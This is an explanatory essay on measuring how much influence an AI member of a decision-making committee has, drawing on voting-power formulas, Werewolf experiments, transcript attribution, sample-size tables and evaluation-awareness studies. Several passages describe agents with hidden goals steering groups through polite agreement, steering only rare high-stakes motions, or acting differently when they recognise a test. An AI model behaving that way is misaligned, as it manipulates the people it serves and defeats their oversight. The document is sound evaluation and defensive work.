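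An evaluator might be able to predict an agent's influence from its general manner. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a 70-item questionnaire and scored the answers from 0 (most accommodating) to 100 (most assertive). They then had the models play Werewolf, a game in which two of the eight players are secretly werewolves who kill another player each night. The other six try to identify the werewolves, and each day everybody talks and votes on whom to expel. One of the six, the seer, can check a player's identity each night, and another, the witch, has one antidote and one poison.

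Each model played 72 games in random roles. The more assertive models won between 40 and 51 percent of their games, and the more accommodating ones between 54 and 57 percent. With 72 games, each win rate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, so the gap between the groups is suggestive at best. He et al. also tried six fixed casts for 20 games each. The werewolves won 9 of 20 games in the two casts with accommodating werewolves, and 2 of 20 in two casts with assertive werewolves. The researchers attribute this to quiet, agreeable players attracting less suspicion.

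That is a plausible warning about AI members with hidden goals, since an agent that is steering the group could have a record full of polite agreement. But the study measures a team's success rather than one model's influence, and a model can be on the winning side because its partner played well or the other team played badly. The models also differed in much more than manner, with GPT-3.5 playing beside Gemini 3.5. Even the accommodating ones scored 86 or more out of 100, so they were accommodating only compared with the others. Language models, most of them also under test, had written 60 of the 70 questions.

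In another 20 games, one person played with seven models. That person's team won 7 of 10 games when it was the larger team and 8 of 10 when it was the werewolves. This is too few games to show much about groups that mix people and models.

### Who made the decision in a transcript

An evaluator can read the transcript and credit each decision to whoever made it, instead of modeling opinions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) did this for about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session. It sorted them into planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change, then attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the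 planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

The number of actions Claude took per instruction in the same sessions supports this division. Claude took about 8 when people kept more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions. So the attributions seem to track how much people leave to the agent. Anthropic notes that sessions are too long and complex for human labels to serve as a firm standard, and its figures exclude sessions that ran without a person taking part.

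Making a decision in a transcript differs from influencing the result. Suppose that in a session with ten planning decisions, the person comes up with three and types "yes" to four that Claude proposes. The last three are defaults that Claude applies and the person never questions. The person made seven of the ten decisions if approval counts as making a decision, but only three if proposing is required. Someone who treats silence as consent could credit the person with all ten.

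These counts don't show what would have happened if Claude had proposed something else. In Anthropic's randomized experiment, changing which side the agent took shifted the analysts' choices of method by 72 percentage points. If the person in this session was as easily swayed, most of the four approvals would have gone to the other option had Claude recommended it. A classifier that credited the approvals to the person would then miss nearly all of Claude's influence.

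Attribution can also exaggerate an agent's influence. Claude may choose a hundred file names without affecting anything the person cares about, or pick the method any competent programmer would have used. Counting decisions gives each of these the same weight as a choice to leave half the data out of an analysis. The count also omits options Claude never mentioned, even though leaving one out may have determined the outcome.

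A transcript is more useful for finding decisions worth testing. The evaluator can pick out the approved proposals with large consequences, restart the session just before each one, and have the agent recommend the alternative. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can at least report separate figures for decisions the person proposed, those they approved, and those they did not intervene in.

### Records that reveal more

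A committee that expects a later evaluation can keep better records from the start. The easiest improvement is for every member, including the AI, to submit a sealed opinion before the discussion. The evaluator can then see who changed their mind, and the AI can't copy its colleagues' opinions, though it can still try to predict them.

The most informative motions are those that the AI's own vote couldn't have carried. Suppose the eight people's sealed opinions are five to three against each of 30 motions, and the AI favors 15 of them and opposes the other 15. If the committee passes 6 of the first group and 1 of the second, at least one person must have switched sides on each motion that passed. The difference of 33 percentage points in pass rates can't come from the AI's vote or from what people thought beforehand. It could still come from the motions themselves, if the AI favored ones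 with hidden merits that would have come out in the discussion anyway.

Chance events can help separate an AI's influence from mere agreement. Suppose an AI writes a sealed opinion on every motion and has no other part in the decision, but a fault in the mail system sometimes keeps the opinion from reaching the members. The outcome matches the opinion on 90 percent of motions when the members receive it and on 75 percent when they don't. Shared evidence, shared training and good prediction account for the 75 percent, and the AI's influence accounts for the other 15 points. With 200 motions of each kind, the uncertainty in that difference would be about 7 points either way. With 100 received opinions and only 20 lost ones, it would be about 20 points, and the evaluator could conclude very little. The faults also have to be unrelated to the motions. If the system fails on the longest papers,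 for example, the lost opinions will mostly concern the hardest decisions, and the two groups of motions won't be comparable.

Speaking order offers a similar comparison if the chair draws it by lot. The evaluator compares how often a colleague's opening statement agrees with the AI's sealed opinion when the colleague speaks just after the AI and when the colleague speaks before it. Later speakers have heard more from everyone, so the evaluator should compare colleagues with the same place in the order. The Werewolf games run by He and colleagues reshuffled the order every round, and their transcripts would allow this analysis. This comparison measures the effect of hearing the AI before speaking, but not any influence its written opinion had before the meeting.

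A change of model version is useful because it alters the agent's views on a known date. The evaluator runs the old and new versions on the same 200 motions, some from before the change and some from after, and finds those on which they disagree. Suppose there are 40 from each period. The committee sided with the new version on 35 percent of the 40 motions from before the change, when that version had not yet taken part, and on 60 percent of the 40 from after. The rise of 25 points suggests that the committee's decisions follow whichever version is taking part, although with so few motions the true rise could be anywhere from about 4 to 46 points.

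Motions on which both versions of the model agree serve as a check. If the committee also began to decide those differently, something besides the update has probably changed, such as the membership or the economy. If the model holds three seats, the comparison measures their combined influence. If the human members use assistants from the same company, the update may also change the advice they get in private. The comparison then includes the model's influence through those assistants as well as through its own seat.

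## Judging what a high or low result shows

An evaluator who uses several of these methods on one AI system will usually get different numbers. The AI member of the committee of nine might have an influence of 0.27 by the count of decisive votes, 0.10 on last year's motions and 0.48 in trial sessions where it also argued its case. All three can be correct, because each comes from a different comparison. The evaluator can use the gaps between them to decide what to check next.

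### When the measurements disagree

An AI member may have plenty of influence under the voting rule even though the records contain hardly any decision that it changed. The people may have agreed with one another, which the evaluator can check by counting how often their sealed opinions split evenly. If the opinions never split evenly, the AI member has had no close vote to decide, but that could change as soon as a few people on the panel are replaced.

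If there were even splits, the agent may have settled them by copying the chair, so the outcome followed the chair's opinion. Assigning the agent a goal is a good test of this. If the outcome now follows the goal, the agent had influence it wasn't using. If it still doesn't, the agent may lack skill, for example by misreading motions or arguing badly. The evaluator can then give the same seat and goal to a stronger model. If that model does better, the committee should expect the AI member's influence to rise with the next upgrade.

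Conversely, an agent with few or no votes that changes the outcome a great deal in trials may be persuading people. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) tested a language model that consulted other models, none of which had a vote, and then made a decision alone. The deciding model became less accurate as the number of misleading advisers grew, and also when the advisers were more capable or wrote longer arguments.

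An agent can also affect a decision through the information it passes on. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) found that an AI facilitator got groups to share more facts, and a wider range of them, without longer discussions. But the groups still struggled to use those facts, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a change in what members know changes what they decide. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) used a design suited to measuring the decision itself, randomly assigning 138 three-person groups to do a hiring task with an AI facilitator for each individual, one for the whole group, or none.

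The evaluator can find which channel is responsible by closing one at a time in randomly chosen sessions. In each of these sessions, members read the original papers instead of the agent's summary, someone else writes the draft, or the organizers enter a random vote in the agent's name.

A strategic calculation may also predict far more influence than an experiment finds. In the budget example, the model of the committee predicts that people will accept any figure at least as close to their ideal as the status quo. Real members might reject a budget of 900,000 dollars on principle, even if the alternative is no budget. Or the agent might keep proposing figures that have no chance of passing. The rejected proposals will help to distinguish these explanations, as will sessions in which a simple program makes the proposals that the calculation recommends. If the program's proposals pass and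 the agent's don't, the agent isn't acting as the calculation assumes, and a better model could close the gap. If the program's proposals fail too, the assumptions about the people are probably wrong.

### When a rule-based figure is an upper limit

It is tempting to read 0.273 as the most influence the AI member could have. This is true only under some conditions. If the agent does nothing but vote, and the others vote without regard to what it wants, its influence can't exceed the probability that it is decisive. When all eight people vote independently with the same probability p of voting yes, that probability is

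$$70\,p^4(1-p)^4$$

The AI member's chance of being decisive is highest when p is one half, where it equals 0.273. This limit still holds if p varies from motion to motion, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. It fails when the people belong to opposing camps, as in the earlier example where the AI member was decisive 52 percent of the time.

A zero that follows from the voting rules is a firmer limit on what a member's vote can do. In the 1958 Council, Luxembourg's vote could not have changed a result, however the other members voted, but Luxembourg could still have tried to influence their votes by talking to them.

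A rule-based figure is not an upper limit on an agent's influence if the agent has a channel that the calculation leaves out. Arguments that move each colleague by 10 percentage points raise the total from 0.273 to 0.479, and an agent that picks the two options on a ballot can control the result without casting a decisive vote. If several directors prepare for the meeting with an assistant that runs on the same model as the AI member, the model also has influence through them. Before calling any figure a maximum, the evaluator should therefore list everything the agent writes, who reads it, and where else the same model is used.

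### What a low experimental result leaves open

A low result shows that the agent exercised little influence under the conditions of that experiment. Other colleagues, motions or settings could give a different result. Felsenthal and Machover observe that persuading another member takes more effort when the two want very different things, especially if the other member cares strongly about the issue. An agent may therefore show little influence in trials with committed opponents even if it would easily sway people with no fixed view. For the same reason, a high result on invented motions in which nobody has a stake may not carry over to decisions that people care about.

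It also matters whether the experiment could have detected influence. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adapts some checks from laboratory measurement to language models. One compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should differ only by chance. Another introduces a change of known strength to see whether the test detects it. For the committee, the evaluator could run two sets of sessions with the same assigned goal, then add a scripted agent that changes the outcome in one session out of ten. If the experiment misses the scripted agent's influence, a low result for the real agent is very weak evidence that it has none.

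A low result can depend on a setting, as one of Kaplan's experiments shows. He trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Although this experiment tested advice rather than influence, an evaluator should still repeat influence trials with every reasoning setting the committee might use.

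#### Influence that an agent rarely uses

An agent might behave unremarkably in 99 decisions out of 100 and steer the other one. Suppose the evaluator runs independent sessions and has a perfect way to tell whether the agent steered each one. The probability of seeing nothing in 299 sessions is

$$(1-0.01)^{299} \approx 0.05$$

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says 299 trials are needed to keep this error below 5 percent. A clean run also gives an upper limit on how often the behavior occurs. After N clean sessions, the limit is 1 − δ^(1/N), where δ is the risk of error the evaluator accepts (5 percent in the table). *CORE-RL* (2026) applies this formula to software agents.

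| Clean sessions | Chance of missing an agent that steers 1% of decisions | Chance of missing one that steers 0.1% | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 1.5% |
| 299 | 5% | 74% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | under 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% |

The assumption of a perfect check is generous, since an evaluator normally can't tell from one session whether the result would have been different under another goal. An evaluator who can only compare pass rates needs far more sessions. If steering 1 percent of decisions moves the pass rate by one percentage point, from around 50 percent, the evaluator needs about 39,000 sessions for each goal to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

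The sessions must also be independent. Kaur, of the security company APIsec, warns against counting a long series of related attempts as separate trials. Suppose 300 decisions come from 30 meetings of 10 motions each, and steering is correlated at 0.1 between motions in the same meeting. Under a standard model for such clusters, the chance of missing the agent's steering rises from 5 to about 12 percent.

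Rare behavior matters more when one system sits on many committees. Steering that occurs at a rate of one in 1,000 would probably not appear in 299 test sessions, but it would appear about 100 times in 100,000 real decisions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to produce an unwanted behavior. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of questions, which let them forecast behavior across up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. A similar forecast might work for influence if the test motions resemble the real ones.

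### Decisive moments and recognized tests

The tested motions may not resemble the real ones if the agent saves its influence for decisions that matter. Suppose 2 percent of motions have very high stakes, and the agent steers half of those and no others. It then steers 1 percent of all motions, and a random sample of 299 would miss the steering 5 percent of the time. Testing five high-stakes motions instead would reduce that chance to 3 percent, but an evaluator who tested only routine motions would never detect the steering, however many they tested.

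Targeted testing takes much less work, but the evaluator has to guess which moments the agent would treat as decisive. Close votes on large sums and votes on the agent's own role are obvious places to start. The statistical limits in the table apply only to the kind of motion in the sample. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that its own certificates for AI agents depend on assumptions that an audit doesn't test.

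An agent may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six openly available models and found internal signals in all of them that separated test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and the internal signals barely helped predict which answers would contain one. An agent's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it mistook a trial session for a real meeting.

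It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. The review in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the effect varies in size and direction between models, and that one study of open reasoning models found small effects at most. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between detecting a test and acting differently because of it, although its detailed analysis of behavior covers a single model.

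Measured influence could also be too high if the agent recognizes that it is being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some bad behavior in tests may come from a tendency to give researchers what they seem to expect, though it does not rule out a more strategic explanation. A model with that tendency might push an assigned goal harder in an experiment than it would in a real meeting.

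Evaluators can at least measure whether an agent recognizes the test, alongside its influence. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports whether models mention without prompting that they are being tested and whether they identify a test when asked, alongside its results on sabotage. Sometimes a trial may not support any conclusion. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. More generally, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful behavior.

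### Influence and intent

Even a perfectly accurate measure of influence wouldn't reveal what the agent wants, because the calculations and experiments leave out its goal. A helpful agent and a hostile one in the same position can therefore get the same score.

Evidence about goals has to come from other tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends assessing what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that models with similar abilities can differ in tendencies such as risk aversion or willingness to speak about things they know little about, and that these differences help predict how well the models perform.

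An estimate of influence becomes more useful in combination with such evidence, because the expected harm depends on both:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{agent seeks harm}) \times \text{rise in its probability} \times \text{cost}$$

Suppose a bad motion would cost a company a million dollars, and the AI member has a 2 percent chance of favoring it. If the AI member votes for the motion and its arguments raise each colleague's chance of voting yes from 50 to 55 percent, the chance that the motion passes rises from 50 to 74 percent. The expected harm is 0.02 × 0.24 × 1,000,000, or 4,800 dollars. The 0.24 increase is about half of the 0.479 found by comparing two opposite goals, because the comparison here is with a neutral member rather than an opponent of the motion.

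The 2 percent is by far the least certain number in that calculation. If it could be anything from 0.1 to 10 percent, the expected harm ranges from 240 to 24,000 dollars. But halving the agent's influence halves the expected harm at every point in that range, so a committee can reduce its risk without knowing the agent's goal. The calculation assumes that the agent is equally persuasive whatever its goal. If the evaluator suspects a particular harmful goal, it would be better to assign the agent that goal and measure its influence.

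*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that a model capable of harm but not inclined to it poses a risk of a different order, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. This is less reassuring for the committee if the agent has a lot of influence, because whoever writes its instructions controls that influence. The probability in the formula then depends on what that person wants.

### Changing the design

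Reducing an agent's influence requires knowing which channel that influence comes from. Each change in this table lowers one of the earlier figures but leaves other channels open.

| Change | Figure it lowers | Before | After | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seat for the model instead of three | Penrose-Banzhaf measure | 0.78 | 0.27 | Drafting, persuasion |
| Median budget instead of the AI's take-it-or-leave-it proposal | Average sensitivity | 0.92 | 0.11 | Persuasion |
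| Simultaneous vote instead of the AI voting first | Influence where later voters follow the lead | 0.50 | 0.27 | Arguments before the vote |
| Deciding by sealed opinions written before discussion | Influence where arguments move each person by 10 points | 0.48 | 0.27 | Papers read beforehand |

A limit on seats should cover related models as well as exact copies, since Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture tend to make the same errors. Taking away drafting rights does not change ψ, so an evaluator who monitored only ψ would conclude that the reform had no effect.

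Simultaneous voting reduces the AI's influence if it usually votes early, but raises it from 0.06 to 0.27 if it usually votes last in a group that follows the leader. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), language models voted on one another's answers to difficult science questions. The answer that received the first vote won 67.8 percent of the time when models could see the votes already cast, compared with 54.1 percent when they couldn't. Disclosing identities raised the share of questions on which the group chose GPT-5's answer from 29.8 to 40.9 percent, and models voted more often for their own answers. Anonymous, simultaneous votes would therefore remove some influence that comes from timing and reputation. For the discussion, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests that a random or rotating speaking order may keep early speakers from having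 too much influence.

Recording opinions before the discussion mainly makes influence easier to measure. It is certain to lower influence only if the committee counts those opinions as the votes, but then the decision loses whatever the members would have learned from one another. If they vote after the discussion as usual, having written down an opinion may still make them slower to change their minds. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that people and language models both gave some weight to their first private answer during a discussion, but that the language models followed the group more closely. Recording opinions may therefore protect a committee of people from influence better than it protects a committee of AI systems.

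Each of these changes also limits an agent that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the correct answer, but on about one question in seven, the majority vote failed even though some model was right. A committee that wants to keep such contributions could let the AI member argue freely but not vote or draft, although the committee would then have to accept the AI's influence through persuasion.

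### A report on the committee of nine

A figure such as "0 percent" is hard to interpret without knowing the number of trials and what counted as a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that one AI developer's published count was of repeated attempts at a single task, while another's was of different tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. A report on an agent's influence needs to state the same details, the channel, and the assumed goals.

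The following report is for a committee with one AI member that votes, argues, and drafts the annual budget. It uses figures from the earlier examples and adds 299 hypothetical sessions in which the agent had no assigned goal.

| Channel | Comparison | Assumed goals | Estimate | Uncertainty | Untested conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, from the rule | AI votes yes or no, others' votes fixed | None for the AI; coin tosses for the people | 0.27 | 0.05 to 0.52 with other assumptions about the people | Vote trading; members who follow the AI |
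| Vote, from records | Same | None for the AI; the people's actual votes | 0.10 (10 of 100 motions) | 0.06 to 0.17 | New members; more divisive issues |
| Budget draft, from the strategic model | Small change in the AI's goal | All budget goals equally likely | 0.92 | Not estimated; depends on the model of the members | Amendments; people who reject offers on principle |
| Vote and arguments, from the experiment | AI told to pass or defeat the motion | Two opposite goals, assigned at random | 0.22 (62 and 40 passes in 100 sessions each) | 0.08 to 0.36 | Other motions; goals of the AI's own |
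| Arguments, from records | AI for or against motions that most people opposed beforehand | The AI's own positions, not random | 0.33 (6 of 15 and 1 of 15 passed) | 0.03 to 0.58 | Merits that emerged in discussion anyway |
| Unprompted steering, from trials | Sessions checked for steering | None assigned | 0 of 299 sessions | Up to 1.0% of sessions | High-stakes motions; sessions the AI recognized as tests |

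The budget draft is the first thing to change, because it has the highest estimate and the committee can remove it without losing the AI member's advice. Before relying on the 0.92, the evaluator should show the eight people a range of draft budgets and see which they accept. The next trials should then use close, high-stakes votes, which were missing from the 299 sessions.
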